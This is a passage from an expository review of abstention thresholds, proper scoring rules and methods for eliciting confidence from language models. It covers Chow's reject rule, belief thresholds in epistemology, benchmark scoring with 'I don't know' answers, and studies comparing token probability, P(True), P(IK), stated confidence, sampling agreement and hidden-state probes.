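Engineers worked out the threshold rule for machines that read printed characters and could pass a doubtful character to a person instead of guessing. Chow studied the design of these machines in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). Kalai and colleagues cite his later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for the idea of penalising errors to control abstention.

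Under Chow's rule, the machine finds the most likely character and accepts it if its probability p is high enough. If an error has a loss of e, a rejection has a loss of r and a correct reading has no loss, accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p)e. The machine should accept when this is less than r, which happens when p exceeds 1 − r/e. On a test with penalty L, an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + L points less. Substituting r = 1 and e = 1 + L gives the threshold L/(1 + L) again.

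Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.72 makes the machine reject another 5% of characters. The machine had about a 0.71 probability of reading each of those characters correctly, so about 29% of them would have been errors, and the overall error rate drops by about 1.5 percentage points. If the machine's probabilities are correct, this calculation doesn't require checking any of the characters.

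*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the machine's probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of object, which worked better on satellite and aerial images. Model C is a simple example of the problem, because it applies the threshold correctly to a confidence that is 0.35 too high. By analogy, a developer whose model is overconfident about medicine but not about geography could require higher stated confidence for medical answers.

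### The same rule for beliefs

William James's two aims lead to the same inequality. If a true belief is worth T, a false one is worth −F and suspended judgement is worth zero, then believing a claim with credence p has an expected value of pT − (1 − p)F, which is positive when p exceeds F/(T + F). James was writing against W. K. Clifford, who thought it always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, which in effect makes F very large compared with T. James replied that evidence cannot determine how to weigh the two aims, and that a person's choice expresses their temperament.

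Isaac Levi turned the idea into a decision theory for belief in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). His believer decides how much to conclude as well as whether to conclude anything. In the simplest case, she lists n rival answers and rejects any with a credence below q/n, where q is a number up to 1 that measures her boldness. She then believes the truth is among the remaining answers. Suppose her credences are 0.40 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, 0.35 that Coppola did and 0.25 that Tarantino did. With q = 0.9, the cut-off is 0.3, so she believes it was Fincher or Coppola. With q = 0.7, she rejects nothing and suspends judgement. "Fincher or Coppola" rules out Tarantino, but a benchmark that has categories only for full answers and "I don't know" gives no credit for it.

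Kenny Easwaran (2016) and Kevin Dorst (2019) studied the simpler choice between believing a claim and not believing it. The Lockean thesis holds that a person should believe a claim exactly when her credence in it is high enough. Dorst derives this thesis from accuracy. Someone who maximises the expected accuracy of her beliefs, with the values T and F above, will believe any claim in which her credence exceeds F/(T + F). This threshold can vary between claims and contexts if T and F do.

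Easwaran starts with a believer who has no credences. If her beliefs are those she would get by applying the threshold to some probability function, no other set of beliefs is certain to do better. He suggests that probabilities may be only a convenient way to describe well-organised beliefs. By the same reasoning, a model that abstains sensibly could behave as if it had a probability for each answer without storing those probabilities.

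Threshold rules lead to what philosophers call the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. On a test with t = 0.9, a model that predicts every ticket will lose gets 999 answers right and one wrong, and earns 990 points out of 1,000, even though it can know that the answers cannot all be true. Lockeans generally accept that rational beliefs can conflict in this way. Levi did not, and his rule avoids the conflict when the rival answers are the 1,000 possible winners. Each has a credence of 1/1,000, which is never below q/1,000, so the believer suspends judgement about which ticket will win.

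### Abstaining and suspending judgement

Abstaining is an act and suspending judgement is a state of mind, and each can occur without the other. A quiz contestant with no idea of the answer will still guess if there is no penalty for a wrong answer. A doctor may believe a diagnosis but decline to state it until the test results arrive.

A test can also change whether a model abstains, without giving it any evidence, by changing the threshold t. A model whose answer has a probability of 0.6 should give it when t = 0.5 and withhold it when t = 0.75. On Dorst's view, the model's belief might change with the stakes in this way, but someone who thinks that evidence alone determines belief will say that only the model's response has changed. The difference between answering and believing is clearer at low thresholds. At t = 0.3, the model should answer the question about *Fight Club* with "Fincher",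 its best answer, which has a probability of 0.4. That answer is more likely wrong than right, and few people would call it a belief.

Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question, not just a lack of belief. Someone who has never wondered how many airports there are in Bolivia has no belief about the number, but hasn't suspended judgement about it either. A model's "I don't know" could come from a lack of information, an even split between two answers, or a question that needs context, like the one about PGGB. The wording of the prompt may also produce it, since, as Moon notes, merely naming the abstention reply can make a model abstain more often. All of these replies score the same zero, so an abstention score assesses a policy for answering, and other evidence is needed to show that the model has suspended judgement.

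### Proper scores as mixtures of thresholds

Scores for stated probabilities are built out of scores for abstention. A user might rely on an answer only if its stated probability x is above some cut-off c. If the penalty is c for relying on a wrong answer and 1 − c for passing over a right one, relying on an answer has the lower expected penalty exactly when its probability of being right exceeds c. For models that get the same number of answers right, this penalty gives the same ranking as the abstention score at t = c.

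We can add up her losses over all cut-offs c from 0 to 1. If the answer is right, she loses 1 − c at every cut-off above x, for a total of (1 − x)²/2. If it is wrong, she loses c at every cut-off below x, for a total of x²/2. Doubling these totals gives the Brier penalty, so the Brier score weights all cut-offs equally.

Weighting each cut-off c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the logarithmic score, with totals of −ln x for a right answer and −ln(1 − x) for a wrong one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that these weights grow without limit near 0 and 1, so decisions at extreme cut-offs count heavily. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score is a mixture of this kind and every such mixture is proper. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Shuford and colleagues had studied the representation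 in 1966, and Schervish generalised it.

The theorem explains why the Brier and logarithmic scores ranked model B and its rival differently. The rival stated 0.99 on 60 answers, of which 55 were right, and 0.01 on the other 40, of which 5 were right. At t = 0.75 the rival scores 0.40 per question and B scores 0.36. At t = 0.95 the rival still answers 60 questions and scores −0.40, while B abstains and scores 0. At t = 0.05 B scores 0.58 and the rival 0.55, because B also answers the 40 questions on which the rival stated 0.01 and so abstains. The rival does better over the wide middle range of thresholds, so it wins under the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score favors B because it puts much of its weight on the extremes, where B does better.

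A score at a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes. At t = 0.75, a model with a credence of 0.8 gets the same score if it states 0.99, since it answers in both cases. To penalise every departure from the true credence, a score must put some weight on every range of thresholds, a condition that *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) states for AI agents that predict whether they will complete a task. Designers can still choose how much weight each range gets. One score in the paper emphasises low thresholds to penalise agents that report likely success on tasks they go on to fail, because such reports can delay a handover to a person.

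AUROC is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) reports David Hand's finding that the AUROC of a calibrated classifier is also a mixture of cost-weighted errors, but with an undesirable distribution of costs. A hospital that compares diagnostic models by AUROC therefore averages over trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms that it would not have chosen.

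### A survey of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined how many influential language model tests use anything like Chow's penalty, which is more than fifty years old. In mid-2025 they reviewed ten benchmarks that appeared on four prominent leaderboards: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A fair reply with some errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

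The ten benchmarks were chosen for prominence, which is the right basis for this survey because developers compete on the tests that leaderboards feature. The sample is small, however, and HELM's full collection includes tests on which "I don't know" is the correct answer. A question in one of them describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb.

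*Measuring short-form factuality* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark that grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible and does not attempt those on which it lacks confidence. However, developers often report only accuracy on SimpleQA.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Designers who penalize errors have usually done so when marking the answers, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", questions that include the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. The rule can also be ordinary accuracy, in which case the model is told that errors carry no penalty and that it should make its best guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should add open rubrics to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main benchmarks still reward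 guessing.

When the prompt said that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of SimpleQA questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. It had been declining questions it was much less likely to get right, but doing so lowered its accuracy under the closed rubric.

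In the main study, Kalai and colleagues examined which scoring system would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. (The instructions published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The technique is a consistency check in which a model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the reply is the first answer. Otherwise, it is "I don't know".

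Under the closed rubric, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers scored the same replies at each penalty. Under the open rubric, the prompt stated the reward for abstaining. Each cell gives the score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
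| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's closed-rubric accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. Judging from the difference between the first two columns, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28 per hundred questions to 9, while its right answers fell from 71 to 61. Across the four models, the check removed between two and four wrong answers for each right one it lost. Under the open rubric, it raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

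The check used a different procedure at zero penalty. Abstaining had no benefit there, so the researchers told the model to pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of declining. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore comes from a second attempt, not from abstention. The researchers justify the change by saying that a system can adapt to a penalty only if the penalty is disclosed. That is fair, but choosing the better of two answers might have raised closed-rubric accuracy too. The study is good evidence that the scoring system affects which designs look worth adopting. It did not train any model under an open rubric, so it doesn't show whether doing so would reduce hallucinations.

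Even without the check, the stated penalty affected the models' behaviour. At L = 1, all four scored higher when the prompt stated the rule than when the researchers applied it afterwards, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models also abstained more with each rise in the threshold. But they still abstained far too rarely. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. By the formula for selective risk, more than a quarter of each model's answers were wrong even when the prompt set the threshold at 75%. Later experiments test whether other models follow stated thresholds better.

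### Which threshold?

Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A closed test with penalties suited to each question could also measure whether a model can work out how serious an error would be, which an open rubric would reveal to it.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) takes the closed approach with commercial systems that look up documents before they answer. It deducts 4 points for an error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%, but does not tell the systems about the penalty, so that it can measure how readily each product abstains as sold. The paper considers 80% the right threshold for a company's knowledge-base assistant. A vendor whose customers prefer a rough answer to none could fairly object that the test penalizes its product for giving them what they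 want.

No single threshold is right for every use, as OpenAI acknowledges in the preprint. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that depends on the problem, the application and the user. OpenAI proposes stating the threshold and not worrying much about its value, which could even be random. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers readily scores best at low values and one that abstains readily scores best at high values. Only a model that is always right scores best at all of them. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust to it and score best at every value.

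This works when one model comes first at every threshold, as B does among A, B and C if ties count. When the order changes with the threshold, as it does for B and its rival, an overall ranking needs weights for the different thresholds, and by Schervish's theorem choosing weights amounts to choosing a proper score. The scoring format also affects the weighting. The version with penalties and the version with a reward for abstaining rank models the same way at any one threshold, but the reward version multiplies every gap between models by 1 − t. At t = 0.9, model C trails B by 3.00 points per question with penalties and by 0.30 with the reward, so a plain average over several thresholds gives far more weight to the strictest one with penalties. Reporting the score at each threshold separately avoids choosing weights, though it may leave no overall winner.

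## Ways to get a confidence figure out of a model

The scoring rules in the last two sections start from a probability x that an answer is right. A weather forecaster states x directly, but researchers can obtain it from a language model in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same answer.

The question "Who directed Fight Club?" can show how these methods differ. Keeling and Street imagine a model that, in 100 runs, answers Fincher 40 times, Coppola 35 times and Tarantino 25 times. Suppose it has replied "David Fincher" in one run. All further figures for this model are also imaginary.

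### Answer-token probability

Software runs the question and answer through the network together and reads off the probability of each answer token, given all the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole string. If "David" has a probability of 0.25 as the first token of the reply and "Fincher" is certain to follow it, the probability of "David Fincher" is also 0.25. The model's other wordings of the Fincher answer, such as "It was Fincher", have a combined probability of 0.15.

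Long answers have tiny products, because each token multiplies in another number below 1. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean,

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens. For "David Fincher" this gives √0.25 = 0.50. The geometric mean removes the effect of length, but it is no longer the probability of any event.

A right answer can be worded in many ways, which split its probability, so any one wording can be improbable. A false sentence can also be probable. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before.

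In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic avoided paraphrases by listing the possible answers in the prompt as (A), (B), (C) and reading the probability the model gave each letter. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated in this format on a wide range of tests. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell because the model chose that option too rarely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also worsened calibration, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored it on three tests.

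Token probabilities have become harder to use, partly because many companies do not release them. In models that reason at length before answering, the probabilities of the last few tokens also carry little information, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, notes that no replacement is generally accepted.

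### P(True)

To calculate P(True), researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. They don't need the model to write a reply. The network gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and software converts the logits a and b of the two options into a probability:

P(True) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Only the difference between the logits matters. If it is 1.4 in favour of "True" for "David Fincher", P(True) is 0.80.

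P(True) concerns the truth of an answer, so paraphrases no longer compete for probability. But it is still the probability of a token, and it depends on the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. On tasks with short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it.

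Most of those results came from models that had only been pretrained. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested P(True) on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and found it less well calibrated than agreement among sampled answers. Developers can recalibrate P(True) on questions with known answers, then use it as an external filter for doubtful replies.

### P(IK)

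P(IK), short for "probability that I know", takes only the question as input. Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output, called a value head, to the network. The head computes one logit z from the network's internal state at the last token of the question, and P(IK) is 1/(1 + e^−z).

To train the head, they sampled 30 of the model's answers to each training question, then added one copy of the question to the training data labelled "I know" for every right answer and one labelled "I don't know" for every wrong answer. *Fight Club* would yield 12 copies labelled "I know" and 18 labelled "I don't know". The training penalty was the logarithmic score, which is lowest for these 30 copies when the head outputs 12/30, so an ideal head would output 0.40. P(IK) is therefore the probability that a sampled answer to the question will be right.

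A model's true P(IK), or probability of "I know", is the chance that an answer it samples is correct, which can differ from whether it knows the answer. Owain Evans suggested the request "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". About three quarters of those numbers are composite, so a model that picked one at random would have a true P(IK) of about 0.75, even if it didn't know which numbers were composite.

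The head is also less reliable on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. After training on trivia alone, it separated the arithmetic problems the model could solve from the others very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, a test of completing passages from stories, the trivia-trained head gave low figures to everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would give.

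A head could predict a model's successes well just by learning which questions are hard in general. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that the head learns something specific to its own model, though the effect was small.

### A percentage stated in words

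The simplest method is to ask the model for a figure. Tian and colleagues prompted models for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct ...". This works on any chatbot, and the figure is presented as a probability that the answer is true.

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on TriviaQA, SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The expected calibration errors for gpt-3.5-turbo were as follows.

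| Source of the figure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Stated confidence did best in the paper by Tian and colleagues, especially when the model had to list four guesses with a probability for each. The companies did not release token probabilities for several of the models, so Tian and colleagues estimated those models' probabilities from ten sampled answers. For those models, the paper therefore does not show that stated confidence beats token probability, though readers have often taken it to show this.

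Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results from GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2. Most stated confidence figures were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, and accuracy was much lower. They suggest that models may imitate the way people talk about confidence. Better prompts reduced the calibration error considerably but did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that uses only a few round numbers gives many right and wrong answers the same figure, and newer models still do this. In Kumaran's experiments, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam.

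A printed number can also leave out information the model has. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared printed probabilities with figures derived from the model's probabilities for candidate phrases. On professional texts, the phrase-based figures raised accuracy by seven percentage points and improved both proper scores. Differences on individual cases also showed that neither set of figures was just a rescaled copy of the other.

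### What "unlikely" means

Chatbots usually express doubt in words such as "probably", and a researcher who wants to score them needs a number for each word. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions. One used numbers from a survey of 123 people. The other used the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions, so if 60% of its "likely" answers were right, "likely" counted as 0.6. On SciQ, the second conversion cut gpt-3.5-turbo's expected calibration error from 0.166 to 0.064. It improved the scores without changing the replies, so it doesn't help a user who reads "likely" in the ordinary way.

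People do not agree on a standard method. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several older studies and finds average probabilities of 0.31 for "somewhat unlikely", 0.20 for "unlikely" and 0.12 for "very unlikely".

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions of probability, ten times each, and compared the replies with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the others, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, though some people put it near 0 and others near 50.

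If a model uses words this way, a patient who reads that "side effects are unlikely" will imagine a lower risk than the number the model assigns to "unlikely". The upward shift may be larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the average difference was only about 2 points, and Petridis and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

They also tested whether each model was consistent with itself by giving it a number, asking for the matching word and then, in a separate query, asking for the number that matched the word. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four models, GPT-5.4-nano and three small open ones, had average errors of 26 to 28, which is worse than the 25 they would have got by always replying "50".

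These tests used words on their own. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others in which models gave the same word a higher number when it was attached to a statement the models took to be true. Word values measured in isolation may therefore be wrong for words in actual answers.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Researchers can also measure confidence by repeated sampling, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. If they run the question M more times after an answer, the confidence in that answer is

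C = (number of runs that give the same answer) / M.

This method needs no access to the network's internals. With enough runs, the figure for Fincher approaches 0.40. With only ten, it would be 0.2 or lower, or 0.6 or higher, about a third of the time.

Counting requires a decision about which answers are the same. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses a second model to group the samples by meaning. Two replies go into the same group if each one implies the other, so "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" count together. If p(m) is the total probability of group m, the semantic entropy is

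H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m).

Entropy is zero if every sample has the same meaning and rises as the samples spread over more meanings. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give an entropy of 1.08, just below the maximum of 1.10 for three meanings. This figure is not a probability. It describes the spread of answers to the question rather than confidence in any one answer, so it would be the same if the 0.40 belonged to Tarantino.

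Agreement measures how likely the model is to give the same answer again. If the model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer every time, with an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, and at a temperature of zero it is 1 whether or not the answer is correct.

Xiong and colleagues tried several variations, such as rewording the question between runs or adding a misleading hint ("I think the answer might be ...") to see whether the model would change its answer. They also weighted each run by its stated confidence. If two runs said Fincher at 90% and 80% and a third said Coppola at 70%, Fincher would get (90 + 80)/240, or 0.71. Sampling helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but no method was consistently best, and all did poorly on questions that required professional knowledge.

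### A probe on hidden states

As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples with known outcomes. The formula resembles the one for P(IK), but Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the value head. Training a probe usually leaves the network unchanged.

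A probe estimates the probability of whatever its training labels recorded. If the labels mark which answers were right, it estimates the probability that an answer is right. *Trust in One Round* (2026) tries to estimate this probability from the last layer's hidden states. Its method needs only one run of the model, which suits companies that cannot afford to sample every answer several times.

Probing requires access to the model's hidden states and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and a probe that works on trivia may fail on medicine. A successful probe shows only that the hidden state contains information about whether the answer is right. The model may never use that information when it answers or states a percentage.

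### One answer, seven figures

For the reply "David Fincher", the imaginary model's stated confidence is 0.95, and a probe trained on right and wrong answers outputs 0.62.

| Method | Figure | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole string | 0.25 | The reply starting with exactly these words |
| Token probability, geometric mean | 0.50 | Nothing; it is an average per token |
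| P(True) | 0.80 | "True" as the verdict on this answer |
| P(IK) | 0.40 | A sampled answer being right |
| Stated percentage | 0.95 | This answer being right, according to the reply |
| Agreement | 0.40 | Another run giving the same answer |
| Probe | 0.62 | This answer being right, according to the classifier |

P(IK) and agreement match here only because Fincher directed the film. If Tarantino had directed it, the agreement for Fincher would still be 0.40, but an ideal P(IK) would be 0.25.

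On a test with a threshold of 0.75, the model would answer if the developer used P(True) or the stated percentage, and abstain if the developer used any of the other five figures. The Brier penalty for this correct answer would range from 0.0025 to 0.5625, depending on the figure used. Two teams could therefore publish very different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. Whether any of the seven figures is the model's credence is a separate question.

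### How the protocol changes the comparison

Studies comparing the methods have disagreed. Tian and colleagues favoured stated confidence, Xiong and colleagues favoured agreement, and Ni and colleagues (2024) favoured token probability for less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that measurement details alone can change which method performs best.

The experiment used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which makes 20 settings. Each setting kept the model's answers, its stated confidence and the marking fixed, and varied only the text in front of the answer when measuring the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The "bare" version of this text was the question followed by "Answer:". The other version was the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability.

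The average token score of the same answers was 0.15 in the bare version and 0.73 after the full prompt. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so stated confidence looked better in the bare version and worse after the full prompt. The change moved the difference in AUROC between the two methods by 0.189 on average, more than the original difference of 0.145. For expected calibration error, the average shift was 0.287 and the original difference was 0.304. By each measure, the better method switched in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only switches too large to put down to chance.

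The average expected calibration error of the token score hardly moved, from 0.309 to 0.308, even though the scores changed a lot. They were usually below the models' accuracy in the bare version and above it after the full prompt, and the two errors happened to be about the same size.

The bare version may be a poor baseline, because a model that sees only a question may be about to write a full sentence, which would make any short answer improbable. Kim and Kang's results give this some support. Most of the difference disappeared when they added an instruction to reply with only a short guess. Moving from that version to the full prompt changed the gap in AUROC by only 0.050, with no clear switches. When the models chose among lettered options, the average change was 0.043, again with no switches. The problem is therefore most serious for free-text answers and for studies that do not report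 the whole prompt.

The way answers are marked also affects the calibration gap. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting an answer that contains it, changed the gap by 0.181 in the bare version but by only 0.005 after the full prompt. The method of calculating calibration error had little effect, at most 0.027 on average.

Stated confidence was also flawed, since it could depend more on an answer's wording than on whether the answer was right. Kim and Kang supplied the answer and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. On TriviaQA, replacing one correct form of a name with the standard form raised the stated confidence by 0.114, while the right answer received only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one. When a model had answered a question wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the right one.

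Kim and Kang conclude that developers should set any threshold for abstaining under the same prompt they will use in practice. They tested short English answers, mostly from small models. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but they did not test commercial models or models that reason before answering.

### Evidence and commitment

Even under a fixed protocol, a confidence figure that predicts right answers may be measuring something else that correlates with being right. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) used a test borrowed from experiments on animal decision-making to examine the difference between the logits of two possible answers, the same kind of quantity that determines P(True).

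Their models made simple visual judgments, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. The researchers created many pictures of equal difficulty that differed only in irrelevant details. If the logit difference reflects the strength of the evidence, it should predict which of these pictures the model gets right. As pictures become easier, the logit difference should also grow for right answers and shrink for wrong ones. It should shrink for wrong answers because a model will misjudge an easy picture only if the irrelevant details push its evidence slightly past the dividing line between the two answers.

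Qwen 2.5 7B, two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 showed both patterns, except that the logit difference for Gemma 3's wrong answers on the contrast task stayed flat instead of falling. The patterns also held when Qwen and Gemma 3 judged which of two cities had more people, though Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time. On more complex questions about blurred scenes, the logit difference still helped predict right answers, but it did not shrink for wrong answers as the pictures became clearer. The researchers draw no conclusion from this, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory no longer makes a clear prediction.

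These results are good evidence that, in simple choices, the logit difference ranks answers by the strength of the evidence for them, but they do not show that it is a probability. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues acknowledge that raw evidence would produce the same patterns. In a further test, a model was prompted to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, mostly those with small logit differences, and was right on 99.95% of the rest. Its ranking was good, but its cut-off was far too strict, since 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also right. With the penalty that matches a 60% threshold, 1.5 points per error, it would have scored about 0.12 per question, compared with about 0.81 for answering everything.

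Stated confidence seems to measure something different. Kumaran's June 2026 paper tested four models without step-by-step reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four with it (Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode). Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate step. It then decided, in response to a new prompt, whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know".

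Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each confidence figure, one for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones and one for how well it separated the answers the model later gave from those it withheld. For the models without reasoning, the second AUROC exceeded the first by a median of 0.13 when they chose from a scale of ten verbal classes, 0.20 when they gave a number, and only 0.02 for calibrated token probability. For the reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

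Part of this could be explained if a model's stated confidence is just a rough estimate of its chance of being right, and the model withholds an answer whenever that estimate is low. Stated confidence would then predict the decision almost perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing from stated confidence everything that token probability could account for. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, what remained should have been noise. But it still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, while predicting correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

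He also trained two probes on the hidden states of Gemma 4 just after it had answered, before the prompt about withholding had appeared. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* had already linked this position to stated confidence. One probe predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. On hidden states from before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about the decision appeared once the model had answered. Kumaran then changed the hidden states along a direction specific to stated confidence, and this changed how often Gemma 4 withheld its answers.

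He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by an answer. The evidence is strongest for the models without reasoning. In those models, token probability predicted correctness clearly better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. The test of the innocent explanation relies on token probability as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer. That assumption is weaker for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven cases that allowed a comparison. The experiment that changed hidden states used only one model.

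Kumaran's result also suggests that a model's confidence can be held and not merely elicited, because the figure predicts the model's later choice before any prompt mentions that choice. But a user who reads "95%" wants to know whether the answer is true, and a measure of the model's readiness to commit is a poor substitute for that.

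## Do models follow a scoring rule they are told?

A model complies with a stated threshold t if it answers when its estimated probability of being correct exceeds t and abstains otherwise. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' main study mostly abstained more as t rose, but at strict thresholds they still answered so often that they would have scored higher by never answering. This could be because their probability estimates were inaccurate, or because the estimates were accurate but the models didn't apply the threshold.

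Moon breaks compliance into conditions that an experiment can test separately. Abstention must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. A model can fail any of these. If it abstains whenever a prompt mentions abstaining, it will abstain often, but at the same rate for every threshold t. If it estimates that every answer is 99% likely to be right, it can apply a threshold of 0.9 perfectly and still answer every question.

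### Naming the reply

Moon tested four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each at three successive stages of post-training. The questions came in equal numbers from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. Some prompts stated only the threshold, in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates on 500 questions were as follows.

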